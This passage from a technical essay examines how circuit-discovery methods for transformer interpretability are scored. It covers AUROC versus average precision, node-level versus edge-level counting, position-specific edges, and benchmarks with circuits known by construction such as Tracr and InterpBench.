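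Readers of circuit discovery papers could make the same mistake. Conmy and colleagues conclude from their comparison with earlier work that ACDC and SP recover most of the circuit behind a behaviour. This is a claim about recall, and neither it nor an AUROC of 0.87 shows how many wrong edges the methods return along with the correct ones.

### The case for AUROC

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the claim that the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is generally better when positives are rare. They found 424 publications that make this claim, 167 of them without a citation. Their own analysis starts by writing both areas in terms of false-positive rates. In the notation used here,

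AUROC = 1 − mean of f,

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) · mean of (f / s).

Both means are taken over the reference edges. For each reference edge, f is the false-positive rate of the circuit made of that edge and every edge ranked above it, and s is the share of all candidate edges in that circuit. The only difference that depends on the method is the division by s, which gives false positives more weight when the circuit is small. In the delayed ranking, f is only 0.01 at every reference edge, but s is also about 0.01, so f / s is close to 1 and the AUPRC is close to 0.

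McDermott and colleagues then consider the effect of correcting a single mistake, which they define as a wrong edge ranked directly above a correct one. The invented model has three such mistakes, including the edges ranked 3rd and 10th. Swapping the edges ranked 3rd and 4th raises AUROC by 1/75, or 0.013, and so does swapping those ranked 10th and 11th. Average precision rises by 0.050 for the first swap but only 0.009 for the second. They conclude that every correction raises AUROC by the same amount, while AUPRC rises more for corrections among high-scoring cases.

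They state this as a theorem about every ranking, but it has exceptions. Moving a correct edge up one place raises the precision at that edge by its old precision divided by its new rank, so a correction further down can be worth more if precision is higher there. Suppose a ranking has 10 wrong edges, then 19 correct ones, then one wrong and one correct. Moving the first correct edge up one place raises the precision there from 0.091 to 0.100. Moving the last one up raises it from 0.645 to 0.667, an increase more than twice as large. The theorem still describes most rankings well, since in most of them precision falls from top to bottom.

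McDermott and colleagues also object to the complaint that AUROCs look misleadingly high. They argue that when someone compares two models, the better model only needs to get the higher score, however high both scores are. This is fair for a comparison, but it doesn't help a reader who takes an AUROC of 0.87 as a measure of how good a circuit is.

They also worry about fairness between groups with different prevalence. In a simulation with prevalences of 5% and 1%, choosing changes by AUPRC mostly improved the ranking within the 5% group, and in one version it made the ranking within the 1% group worse. Choosing changes by AUROC improved both. A similar bias could affect circuits. If most of the edges into one group of heads are in the reference while other parts of the circuit are sparse, a method could get a high average precision from the dense part alone.

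### Which argument applies to circuits

When researchers compare methods on one graph with one reference, the prevalence is the same for every method, so AUROC's independence from prevalence is no advantage. The choice of metric then depends on which mistakes matter most. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when nobody knows how people will use the model. They recommend AUPRC when false positives waste a lot of resources and only the top candidates go on to further testing, as in a search for drug molecules. Circuit discovery usually resembles the drug search, because researchers want a small circuit and spend hours on each component. This favours average precision, unless the method is only a filter for a slower search.

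Edges missing from the reference affect average precision far more than AUROC, so average precision should be interpreted cautiously. If a method ranks all 37 docstring edges perfectly but puts one other edge above them, its average precision drops from 1 to 0.91, while its AUROC drops by less than 0.001. The penalty is the same even if the extra edge belongs to the circuit and the reference omits it.

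When comparing tasks, it matters that ROC curves don't depend on prevalence. A method with a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 has a precision of 0.34 on IOI and 0.11 on greater-than, although it separates correct from wrong edges equally well on both. Boyd and colleagues advise against averaging precision-recall areas over tasks with different prevalence, because the lowest possible area also depends on prevalence. In a film database they use as an example, the lowest possible area is 0.31 for predicting a person's gender, because about half of the statements are true, and close to zero for predicting a genre.

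However, AUROC is independent of prevalence only if the additional wrong edges resemble those already in the graph. The table illustrates this for the delayed ranking by comparing two ways to remove 90% of its wrong edges, either from the bottom of the ranking or at random.

| Graph | Prevalence | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 999,000 wrong edges | 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Without the lowest-ranked 90% | 1% | 0.90 | 0.05 |
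| Without a random 90% | 1% | 0.99 | 0.31 |

Removing wrong edges at random raises average precision sixfold but leaves AUROC unchanged. Removing only the lowest-ranked wrong edges lowers AUROC, while average precision stays the same because those edges rank below every correct one. A graph with many edges that any method would discard can therefore raise every method's AUROC. Neither metric is reliable for comparing tasks unless their graphs have similar kinds of wrong edges.

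A researcher who receives a short list of edges needs to know how many of them are likely to be right. Precision, unlike the false-positive rate, measures this, so Saito and Rehmsmeier's argument applies directly. McDermott and colleagues' recommendation for drug candidates leads to the same conclusion. But the researcher doesn't need the area under a curve, because precision at the length of the list is more useful than an average over lists they will never read.

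### Other summary numbers

Several other scores emphasize the part of the ranking that matters for small circuits. The table lists these scores for the delayed and split rankings.

| Score | Delayed ranking | Split ranking |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Precision in the top 1,000 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Partial AUROC up to a false-positive rate of 0.001 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Partial AUROC up to a false-positive rate of 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
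| F1 with 1,000 edges kept | 0 | 0.99 |
| F1 with 10,990 edges kept | 0.167 | 0.165 |
| Average precision | 0.047 | 0.99 |
| Average precision divided by prevalence | 47 | 990 |

Precision at the reference circuit's size is the easiest to interpret, and its chance level is the prevalence. But it ignores how edges are ordered above or below that cutoff. If two methods both find 30 of the 37 docstring edges in their top 37, they score the same even if one ranks the remaining seven next and the other ranks them last.

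Partial AUROC is the area under the left end of the ROC curve, divided here by the largest area possible in that range so that a perfect ranking scores 1. Its value depends heavily on where the range ends. In this graph, a false-positive rate of 0.1 allows 99,900 wrong edges, about 100 times the number in the circuit. A limit of π / (1 − π) allows as many wrong edges as there are reference edges. That limit is about 0.001 for this graph, 0.033 for IOI, 0.028 for docstring and 0.008 for greater-than. Using one limit for all three tasks would therefore allow many more wrong edges per reference edge on greater-than than on the other two.

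Saito and Rehmsmeier discuss two related scores. ROC50 counts the true positives found before the 50th false positive, so its cutoff is a number of edges rather than a rate. Concentrated ROC keeps the whole curve but stretches its left end. With the stretching parameter from their plots, the delayed ranking still scores 0.93, close to the split ranking's 0.99, because separating them at a prevalence of 0.1% would require a much stronger stretch. They note that the right parameter is usually unknown.

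F1 is the harmonic mean of precision p and recall r, 2pr / (p + r). It scores a single circuit, so it can be computed for one run of ACDC without ranking edges or interpolating, but its value depends on the threshold. The split ranking has a much higher F1 when 1,000 edges are kept, while the delayed ranking has a slightly higher F1 when 10,990 are kept. A paper that reports the highest F1 from a sweep has again used the reference to choose the threshold. A fair comparison would state in advance either the threshold or the number of edges to keep.

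Dividing average precision by prevalence gives the improvement over chance. People who reconstruct gene regulatory networks, where an edge means that one gene's product controls another gene, often use this ratio. In *Deep and Probabilistic Models for Gene Regulatory Network Inference*, for example, Skok Gibbs (2026) compares methods by how far their AUPRC exceeds that of a random predictor. Within one task, the ratio ranks methods in the same order as average precision. But its maximum is 1/π, where π is the prevalence, so a perfect method scores 32 on IOI, 37 on docstring and 126 on greater-than. Averaging the three ratios therefore gives greater-than most of the weight.

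Boyd and colleagues consider normalising by the chance level but reject it, partly because the range of scores would still depend on prevalence. Instead, they subtract the minimum area and divide by 1 minus that minimum, so that the worst ranking scores 0 and the best scores 1 on every task. The prevalence of these circuits is so low that the minimum is close to 0 and the adjustment changes little, with an area of 0.50 on IOI becoming 0.49. The adjustment doesn't correct for the greater difficulty of finding a rare circuit.

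Ratios to chance are hard to interpret, as Polanco and Newman's drug-disease network shows. It has 8,946 known treatments among about 4.4 million possible drug-disease pairs, a prevalence of 0.2%. To test their algorithms, they removed a small share of the known links and checked how highly each algorithm ranked the removed ones. The best AUROC was above 0.95 and the best average precision was almost a thousand times the chance level, but no single algorithm achieved both.

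The ratio can be almost a thousand because only the removed links count as positives in the test, which lowers the prevalence below 0.2%. At 0.2%, even a perfect ranking would score only 489 times chance. If the removed links were a tenth of the total, the prevalence would be about 0.02% and the maximum ratio nearly 4,900. Polanco and Newman also point out that an earlier study had an artificial advantage in precision because its network was denser. That network has 466,656 links among 9.2 million pairs. If a test removed a tenth of these links, the prevalence would be about 0.5%, and average precision could not exceed about 190 times chance.

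## Counting nodes and counting edges

Most of the areas reported so far are computed over edges. SP and HISP choose components, so Conmy and colleagues convert their results by counting every edge between two chosen components as kept. ACDC and EAP choose edges, so comparing their circuits with a list of nodes requires the opposite conversion. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, follow the common rule of including both ends of every kept edge.

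### Converting between the two

In the invented model with 20 edges, the reference edges run from the input to A and to C, from A to C, from C to N, and from N to the output. The correct components are therefore A, C and N, and the wrong ones are B and M.

Suppose SP keeps exactly A, C and N. It has made no mistakes when scored by nodes. But these components, the input and the output have ten edges between them, and only five are in the reference. The other five are wrong: input to N, input to output, A to N, A to output, and C to output.

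If SP also keeps B, it makes one node error but adds four wrong edges, one from the input to B and one each from B to C, N and the output. The table gives the errors, both wrong and missing items, for these circuits and three others.

| Circuit | Errors by nodes | Errors by edges |
|---|---|---|
| All edges between A, C and N | 0 | 5 |
| All edges between A, B, C and N | 1 | 9 |
| All edges between A and N | 1 | 7 |
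| The five reference edges, plus B to C | 1 | 1 |
| The reference edges without input to C, plus A to N | 0 | 2 |

Only an edge-selecting method could return the circuits in the last two rows. When we count nodes, a wrong edge between two correct nodes doesn't count as an error. A wrong edge from B still does, and it raises the node-level false-positive rate more than the edge-level rate, because B is one of only two wrong nodes, while the edge is one of 15 wrong edges.

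The edge from B to C also has no effect in a test with corrupted prompts. B receives no clean input, so it sends C the same corrupted value that C would receive if the edge were pruned. Conmy and colleagues removed such edges from one of their IOI circuits because removing them doesn't change the computation. A scorer who doesn't remove them still counts B as a kept node.

Scattered errors would lower an edge-selecting method's node-level scores much more on a large graph. Each head in GPT-2 Small touches at least 415 candidate edges. If a method kept a random 1% of the edges outside the circuit, about 98% of the irrelevant heads would have at least one kept edge and count as wrong nodes. At 0.1%, about a third would. ACDC's node-level scores are far too good for its errors to be spread this way, so the wrong edges must be concentrated on relatively few nodes.

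### Prevalence and the weight of each node

The IOI circuit has 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, or 18%, but its reference list has only 1,041 of 32,923 edges, or 3.2%. Because of this difference, a method with a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 has a precision of 0.78 on heads but only 0.34 on edges. All 12 MLPs have edges in the reference list, so including them as nodes raises the correct share to 38 of 156, or 24%.

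Node scores are also coarser than edge scores. Moving one of the 26 heads from the top of a ranking to the bottom lowers the node-level AUROC by about 1/26, or 0.038. Moving one reference edge the same way lowers the edge-level AUROC by about 0.001.

Counting nodes gives each component the same weight, while counting edges weights a component by how many edges it has. In the invented model, C is an endpoint of three of the five reference edges, and A is an endpoint of two. If SP misses C, recall falls to 0.67 by nodes and 0.40 by edges. If it misses A, recall falls to 0.67 by nodes and 0.60 by edges.

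On IOI, this gives more weight to the MLPs, whose edges Conmy and colleagues added in bulk. Based on the layers of the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found, 567 reference edges run from MLPs to heads and 123 run from heads to MLPs, together making up 66% of the list. A method's edge-level score on IOI therefore depends mostly on these edges, while a score over the 26 heads leaves them out.

### Whether node counting is fairer to SP and HISP

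Conmy and colleagues also computed node-level areas under the curve. They consider the node-level test less appropriate for ACDC but fairer to SP and HISP. The table compares node-level and edge-level areas when the methods optimise KL divergence and use corrupted activations.

| Task | Counted by | ACDC | SP | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | edges | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Docstring | nodes | 0.950 | 0.928 | 0.881 |
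| Greater-than | edges | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Greater-than | nodes | 0.890 | 0.827 | 0.642 |
| IOI | edges | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| IOI | nodes | 0.880 | 0.842 | 0.668 |

ACDC has the largest area on every task whether we count edges or nodes. Counting nodes doesn't bring SP or HISP much closer to ACDC on average, which suggests that edge counting wasn't holding them back. SP's average gap to ACDC hardly changes, going from 0.046 to 0.041, while HISP's grows from 0.14 to 0.18. HISP gets closer on docstring, where it gains 0.076 and ACDC loses 0.032, but it falls further behind on the other two tasks.

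The same pattern holds in the other setups. ACDC, the only one of the three methods that selects edges, gains the most from counting nodes instead of edges. Across the 12 combinations of three tasks, two objectives and two kinds of replacement value, its area rises by 0.056 on average, while SP's rises by 0.007 and HISP's falls by 0.035.

Counting nodes instead of edges raises ACDC's area most with the task measure and corrupted prompts, from 0.461 to 0.766 on greater-than and from 0.589 to 0.777 on IOI. This fits the earlier explanation that ACDC discards many reference edges with tiny effects under this objective, since a head that has lost most of its edges still counts as found if one remains. SP still has the largest node-level area on all three tasks in this setup, whereas each method leads on one task when edges are counted.

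HISP's drop on IOI is harder to explain. HISP may rank the MLPs highly and many of the heads poorly. It would then recover a large share of the reference edges between the MLPs and the heads it finds, but score worse when all nodes count equally. The areas alone can't confirm this, because they don't show the ranking.

There is still a good argument for counting nodes. SP cannot keep A and N while pruning the edge between them, so an edge-level score penalises it for including an edge it cannot remove separately. The size of this penalty depends on the graph. Conmy and colleagues also tested two tiny models compiled from known programs, whose reference circuits have 10 and 15 edges. With zeros as replacement values, SP scored 1.000 by nodes on both models but only 0.829 and 0.801 by edges. SP had found exactly the right nodes, so the lower edge scores came entirely from extra edges between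 them.

The same penalty is much smaller on GPT-2 Small. If a method kept exactly the 26 IOI heads and all 12 MLPs, the conversion would give it 1,848 edges, including all 1,041 in the reference. The 807 wrong edges are only 2.5% of those outside the reference, so the area under its ROC curve would be at least 0.975. The conversion therefore explains little of why SP scored 0.823 and HISP 0.789, and their main problem on IOI must be the choice of nodes. Precision suffers much more, since it would be 0.56 even for a method that chose every node correctly.

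Another way to make the comparison fairer is to let SP choose edges. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tested SP with masks on nodes and with masks on edges, and scored both versions by edges on small models with known circuits. The edge version came a close third behind ACDC and EAP-IG, while the node version was clearly worse than ACDC. Both versions rely on gradients, so the difference probably comes from what they mask. A method that can only choose nodes is limited when the goal is to find edges, and scoring by nodes hides that limitation.

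### Query, key and value inputs

How finely the graph divides a head also affects the score. Suppose the reference contains the edge from A to C's query, but ACDC keeps the edge from A to C's value instead. If the query, key and value inputs are separate, ACDC has missed one edge and added a wrong one. If the scorer first merges the three inputs, both the reference and ACDC's circuit contain an edge from A to C, so the scorer counts one correct edge instead of two errors.

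Merging after the search never increases the number of errors, because a wrong merged edge contains at least one wrong separate edge, and a missing merged edge contains at least one missing separate edge. The rates can still get worse, because merging also reduces the number of correct edges kept. Suppose a method keeps three correct edges, from A to C's query, key and value, and one wrong edge elsewhere. Precision is 0.75 with separate inputs. Merging leaves one correct edge and one wrong one, so precision falls to 0.50.

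If the edges are merged before the search, a patch changes all three of C's inputs from A at once, so ACDC measures their joint effect and may keep different connections. It also has far fewer edges to test, so the IOI run that found nine correct heads took only eight minutes.

HISP can keep some of a head's three inputs and drop the others, so anyone computing a node-level score has to decide whether keeping only C's query counts as finding C. If it does, HISP can find a correct head by keeping any one of its three inputs, but it can also include a wrong head the same way.

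### Separate token positions

Most discovery methods use one edge between two components for all token positions. If ACDC keeps the edge from A to C, that edge stays at every position in the prompt. Haklay and colleagues extend EAP to a graph with a separate copy of each component at each position. They also add edges between copies of an attention head at different positions, since attention is how information moves between positions. Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores each edge separately.

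They identify two problems with summing an edge's scores over positions. First, the scores can cancel. An edge that scores +100 at one word and −100 at another totals zero, so a method would prune it despite its large effects, which lowers recall. Second, small scores can accumulate. An edge that scores 1.5 at each of two words totals 3 and ranks above an edge that scores 2 at one word and 0 at the other. This can favour edges that matter little at any single position, and so lower precision.

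Haklay and colleagues measured both problems with EAP on IOI in GPT-2 Small. To test for cancellation, they compared a ranking that takes absolute values before summing over positions with one that takes them afterwards. The two rankings disagreed on 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.9% for the same ranking method on different samples of the data. To test for overestimation, they compared ranking edges by the sum of their absolute scores with ranking them by their largest absolute score at any position. These rankings disagreed on 17.5% of the top 1%, compared with 3.6% between samples.

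These tests compare two rankings with each other, so they are evidence that ignoring positions changes which edges a method selects, but they don't measure recall or precision against a reference circuit. Haklay and colleagues judge the circuits by faithfulness. On the greater-than task, PEAP reached similar faithfulness with orders of magnitude fewer edges than the version without positions. Part of this reduction is by construction, because a circuit without positions has to include each of its edges at every position.

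Using a reference that specifies positions would heavily penalize a method that ignores them. Suppose the prompt has 15 tokens and the edge from A to C matters only at the last one. If the method selects this edge, it keeps all 15 copies, and 14 of them are wrong. Conversely, merging PEAP's positions to compare it with a standard edge list would give PEAP full credit for an edge it had found only at the wrong position.

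Position-specific scoring also needs a way to line up prompts of different lengths. Haklay and colleagues use schemas, which divide each prompt into labelled spans that play the same role across prompts. In a sentence about how long an event lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" can both fill the subject span, despite having different numbers of tokens. The search then treats each span as one position. A reference list could use the same spans, but scores against it would depend on where someone drew the boundaries.

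### Ten circuit sizes in IBCircuit

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, used node-level ROC curves to test a method that doesn't need corrupted prompts for its search. It replaces the output h of each attention head with

λh + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is random noise with the same mean and variance as the head's usual output, and λ is a learned weight between 0 and 1. Training adjusts all the weights together. One part of the objective keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones, and another penalises the heads for passing on more information than necessary. The heads with the highest weights form the circuit.

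Bian and colleagues compared their method with SP, ACDC and node-level attribution patching on IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 Small. For each method, they scored circuits at ten sizes, from 10% to 100% of the nodes, and joined the points on the Pareto frontier with pessimistic steps. Their method had the best curve on IOI but did worse than ACDC on greater-than. They suggest that greater-than is harder for their method because many years are correct.

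Ten circuit sizes leave large gaps between the points on the curve. With 144 heads, the two smallest circuits have about 14 and 29 heads, and the 26-head IOI circuit falls between them. A perfect ranking would score only 0.988, and random guessing would score about 0.45. These limits apply equally to every method, but the order of the top 14 heads has no effect on the curve, and ACDC's nine-head IOI circuit would be too small to appear on it.

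ACDC's node scores in this test also differ from those of Conmy and colleagues. Bian and colleagues scored each node by the effect of removing it from the model, instead of checking whether it had a kept edge. Their ACDC curve is therefore not a replication of the node-level area of 0.880 on IOI. They also ran an edge version of their own method but evaluated it by faithfulness, so their ROC curves don't measure how well it recovers edges.

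### Keeping every outgoing edge

Converting components into edges also affects faithfulness. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared two ways to test the circuits they found for copying words in Pythia models. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges that ACDC selected, while source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any node with at least one selected outgoing edge.

For the reference circuit in the invented model, source-level evaluation keeps every edge out of the input and nodes A, C and N, which makes 13 edges instead of five. The three that run into B and M have no effect, because the test still patches every edge out of B and M. The other ten are the ones SP gets credit for when it selects A, C and N.

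Bayat Makou and colleagues applied both tests to the edges shared by the circuits for all five of their word-frequency conditions. With only these edges, accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across the five models. With all outgoing edges of the same source nodes, it ranged from 0.51 to 0.99. The increase was smallest in the 70-million-parameter model, at 0.22, and largest in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, where accuracy rose from 0.12 to about 0.97. A researcher who used only the source-level test would conclude that this small set of edges was nearly enough to do the task in the largest model.

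This result concerns faithfulness, not recovery. There is no reference circuit for the copying task in these models, so the extra edges can't be scored as correct or incorrect, and the increase in accuracy doesn't mean that ACDC found more correct edges. Adding edges between selected components usually improves faithfulness because it gives clean information more routes to the output, but any added edges that are not in a reference circuit lower precision.

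## Scores on models whose circuit is known by construction

People worked out the reference circuits for IOI, greater-than and docstring, and may have missed edges or included irrelevant ones. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a model around a chosen circuit. They either compile a program into a transformer's weights or train a transformer to follow the program's internal steps.

### Compiling a program into weights

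Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns programs written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) into transformers. RASP is a small language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. Tracr uses MLPs for operations that apply a function to each position separately, and attention heads for operations that select positions and combine their values. Each variable in the program has its own directions in the residual stream.

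One program, which Conmy and colleagues call tracr-xproportion, calculates at each position what share of the tokens so far are "x". For the list a, x, b, x, the output is 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5. The compiled model has two layers with one head each. The MLP in the first layer writes 1 at every position with an "x" and 0 elsewhere. The head in the second layer attends equally to the current position and all earlier ones, and averages these values. At the last position, it averages 0, 1, 0 and 1 to get 0.5. The other head and MLP are unused, so Tracr sets their weights to zero.

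The program determines the reference edges, so nobody has to find them by experiment. Its circuit has 10 edges. A second program, tracr-reverse, reverses a list, and its circuit has 15 edges in a three-layer model.

### Perfect scores with zeros, poor ones with corrupted inputs

Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC, SP and HISP on both models. The methods minimised the squared distance between the model's output and the correct list, because these models don't output probabilities. The table gives the edge-level areas under the curve.

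| Replacement values | Task | ACDC | SP | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corrupted input | tracr-xproportion | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| corrupted input | tracr-reverse | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |
| zeros | tracr-xproportion | 1.000 | 0.829 | 0.679 |
| zeros | tracr-reverse | 1.000 | 0.801 | 0.577 |

On GPT-2 Small, ACDC did worse with zeros than with corrupted prompts. On compiled models it did better with zeros, because an unused component outputs exactly zero. Patching that component's edges with zeros changes nothing, so ACDC removes them at any positive threshold. Patching a reference edge with zeros erases the variable it carries, which changes the output.

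The corrupted activations came from a different list in the same dataset. An edge seems irrelevant under this kind of patch if it carries the same value for both lists, as an edge that carries only position information does. Conmy and colleagues therefore randomised the position information in the corrupted inputs. Without this change, ACDC recovered none of the components that depend only on position.

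Other values can still coincide. The program needs a list's length to reverse it. If both lists have four items, patching an edge that carries the length has no effect, so ACDC prunes an edge that the program needs. This probably explains much of the 0.200 on tracr-reverse. Missing edges alone can produce a score that low. With pessimistic steps, a sweep whose best circuit has 3 of the 15 reference edges and no others scores exactly 0.200.

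The program determines which edges carry a variable, but whether that variable changes under a patch depends on the inputs chosen. Even a reference known by construction therefore assumes a particular kind of patch. Miller and colleagues corrected a mismatch between the reference and the patch when they got perfect recovery on these models.

HISP's scores are the same with both kinds of replacement value, as they nearly always were on the other tasks. One possible reason, specific to compiled models, is that their answers are almost exact, so the squared error is near its minimum and its gradient is close to zero. HISP multiplies by that gradient, which leaves it little to rank by.

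Conmy and colleagues also write that ACDC has a larger area under the curve than both other methods on tracr-reverse. This is true only when zeros are used instead of corrupted inputs. With corrupted inputs, the setup they are discussing, their table gives HISP a score of 0.577 and ACDC 0.200.

Bhaskar and colleagues found that Edge Pruning also recovers the circuits of two Tracr models exactly. This is a good but easy check of the method, because a compiled model has no redundant paths for a variable, unlike GPT-2 Small, where repeated runs of the method gave different circuits.

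### Training a network around a circuit

Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench because Tracr's models differ so much from trained ones. Most weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero, and no two features share directions. A discovery method that does well on these models may simply be good at finding the few components that aren't zero.

InterpBench keeps Tracr's circuit but trains a new network to implement it. Gupta and colleagues assign each node of the compiled model to a node of the new one, then use interchange intervention training. They run both models on one input, replace the output of a node and its corresponding node with their values from a second input, and penalise the new model if its answer differs from the compiled model's.

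This penalty can be zero even when a node outside the circuit affects the output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and the new network adds up the outputs of three nodes, A, B and C, of which only A belongs to the circuit. A outputs 3x + 2, B outputs x, and C outputs −x, so the total is always correct. For x = 2 the network outputs 8. Replacing A's output with its value for x = 5 gives 17, the correct output for x = 5, so the penalty is zero. But replacing B's output with its value for x = 5 gives 11, so B affects the output although it is outside the circuit.

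Gupta and colleagues solve this problem by adding a second penalty, the strictness loss. They replace the output of a node outside the circuit and penalise any change in the answer. B can then no longer vary with x in a way that affects the answer. They call the combined method strict interchange intervention training (SIIT).

B can still add a constant to the answer. If A outputs 3x − 2, B always outputs 4 and C outputs 0, the network passes both tests, but replacing B's output with zero lowers the answer by 4. Gupta and colleagues found this pattern in their trained models. When they replaced activations with means, only circuit nodes affected the output, but when they used zeros, some other nodes did too. Zeros are therefore the right patch for a Tracr model but a poor one for an InterpBench model, even when both have the same circuit.

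Of the collection's 86 models, 85 come from Tracr programs and one implements a simplified IOI circuit with three heads. The networks have up to four heads per layer, rather than Tracr's usual one or two, so that some heads can be outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 models in their main evaluation until, on held-out inputs, every replacement inside the circuit gave the program's answer and no replacement outside it changed the answer.

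InterpBench checks in two ways whether SIIT models resemble normally trained ones. For one task, it compares the weights of an MLP and finds that their distribution in the SIIT model is close to that in a normally trained model. For 11 tasks, it runs ACDC at various thresholds, removes the nodes ACDC rejects and measures accuracy. The accuracies of SIIT models correlate more strongly with those of normally trained models than the accuracies of Tracr models do.

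This removes the largest sources of error in the older references, such as edges that nobody tested or that someone added in bulk. But it doesn't fully guarantee that the edge list is correct, because both penalties act on whole nodes and constrain the edges between circuit nodes only indirectly. For example, neither penalty specifies whether a head should receive a variable through its query or its key. InterpBench avoids that ambiguity by merging a head's three inputs before scoring.

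On tasks with discrete answers, the accuracy tests also allow a node outside the circuit to shift the probabilities slightly, as long as the top answer stays the same. ACDC with KL divergence and a very low threshold could detect this shift and keep the node's edge, which the score would count as a false positive.

### Five methods on sixteen models

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main models to compare ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and the node and edge versions of SP. They computed an edge-level AUROC for each method on each model, showed the results as box plots, and compared the methods with a Mann–Whitney U-test, which checks whether one set of scores tends to be higher than another.

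ACDC did significantly better than every method except EAP-IG. Against node-level SP, the p-value was about 0.0004 and the effect size, Â₁₂, was 0.742, meaning an AUROC drawn at random from ACDC's results has a 74% chance of exceeding one drawn from SP's, counting ties as half.

An effect of 0.742 and a p-value of 0.0004 are inconsistent if each method has 16 scores, because that effect would then give a p-value of about 0.02 in this test. A p-value of 0.0004 would require roughly 35 scores per method, or a different test, such as one that compares the methods model by model. The advantage over SP is probably real in either case, but its strength is less certain than the smaller p-value suggests.

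Gupta and colleagues also conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks because the test found no significant difference. This conclusion is too strong, since a small sample can easily miss a moderate difference. EAP-IG also did not differ significantly from edge-level SP, but ACDC did, so the same reasoning would make EAP-IG equal to two methods that differ from each other.

EAP performed poorly, perhaps because of how the models were built. Gupta and colleagues found that SIIT models had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until the models' answers were perfect. EAP, SP and EAP-IG all depend on gradients, but the small gradients didn't seem to worsen EAP-IG's results.

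A method could fail on these small models because their gradients are unusually small, yet still work on a language model without such small gradients. This weakens Gupta and colleagues' argument that the benchmark is a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that fails on it won't give faithful results on large language models. Success on the benchmark doesn't guarantee success on a language model either, because each network performs a single algorithmic task, while a language model performs many with the same weights.

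### A known IOI circuit in the MIB benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) judge circuits mainly by faithfulness in *MIB*, a benchmark for several kinds of interpretability method. They measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and compute an area from the resulting curve. Nobody knows the best possible area for an ordinary language model, so they added a model trained in the style of InterpBench to contain a known IOI circuit, and they report the edge-level AUROC on it.

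| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 0.81 |
| EAP with mean activations | 0.78 |
| EAP with learned replacement values | 0.77 |
| Uniform gradient sampling, which learns a mask over edges | 0.74 |
| EAP with corrupted prompts | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating inputs | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes, which compares vectors without patching | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching on nodes, with averaged gradients | 0.62 |
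| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Attribution patching on nodes | 0.30 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 |

The last score is the most surprising. Patching each edge gives its exact effect, which EAP only estimates, yet the exact effects rank the edges worse than random scores do. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few prompts for this slow method, and that the effect of changing one edge may not predict the effect of changing several together. The second reason applies equally to EAP, which scores much higher. A reversed sign could also produce this pattern, though this is only a guess, based on the fact that flipping the ranking would turn 0.28 into 0.72, almost the same as EAP's 0.73.

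The exact method also gives some of the most faithful IOI circuits in GPT-2 Small. EAP-IG with interpolated inputs, which Mueller and colleagues consider the best overall on faithfulness, scores slightly below plain EAP here. But this column covers only one model and one circuit, and random scores got an AUROC of 0.44 when the expected value is 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths between methods may well be noise.

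### Learning from circuits that are already known

Known circuits can also serve as training data. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), Tan, Maynard and colleagues use them to train a graph neural network, which passes information along the connections of a graph, to predict which edges belong to a circuit. For each edge, their method, Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), takes the clean and corrupted activations of the sending node, the gradient at the receiving node, and three quantities derived from these and the model's weights. In the version they selected, consecutive edges on a path exchange information before each gets a score.

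They also adapted PGExplainer, which explains the predictions of graph neural networks. The adapted version trains a small network to score the edges of one model, so that patching the low-scoring edges changes the model's output as little as possible. Unlike GCL, it doesn't need known circuits for training.

To test GCL fairly, Tan and colleagues had to keep similar circuits from appearing in both the training and test data. They started with 84 InterpBench models and found that 48 of them had the same circuits as 8 others once a head's inputs were merged. The benchmark therefore has far fewer distinct circuits than models. They also tried to train models for 30 more programs, but only 8 passed their checks, so the collection favours programs for which this kind of training works.

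The final split has 25 training cases and 16 held-out test cases. The held-out graphs have between 110 and 1,520 edges, with a median of 262. For models with four heads per layer, the edge formula used earlier for GPT-2 Small gives exactly 110 edges with two layers, 262 with three and 1,520 with seven. The median reference circuit contains 5.7% of the edges, a higher prevalence than in any of the three tasks with circuits found by hand.

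### Ten circuit sizes or every threshold

Tan and colleagues computed AUROC in two ways. Their main version follows MIB: it plots one point on the ROC curve for each of ten circuit sizes and joins the points with straight lines. EAP-IG had the highest median AUROC, followed by PGExplainer with 0.950 and GCL with 0.946.

The second version uses every distinct edge score as a threshold for GCL, PGExplainer, EAP and EAP-IG. ACDC and SP don't provide edge scores here, so they have one point for each of the 16 settings in their sweeps. The order changes considerably. ACDC leads with a median of 0.979, just ahead of EAP-IG with 0.975, while PGExplainer falls from 0.950 to 0.887. GCL has 0.945, but with a different network design, because Tan and colleagues selected the design again under the new scoring.

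The ten sizes are much coarser on these graphs than on a large language model. The table shows the largest number of whole edges each size allows.

| Share of edges | 110 edges | 262 edges | 1,520 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.005 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 2 | 15 |
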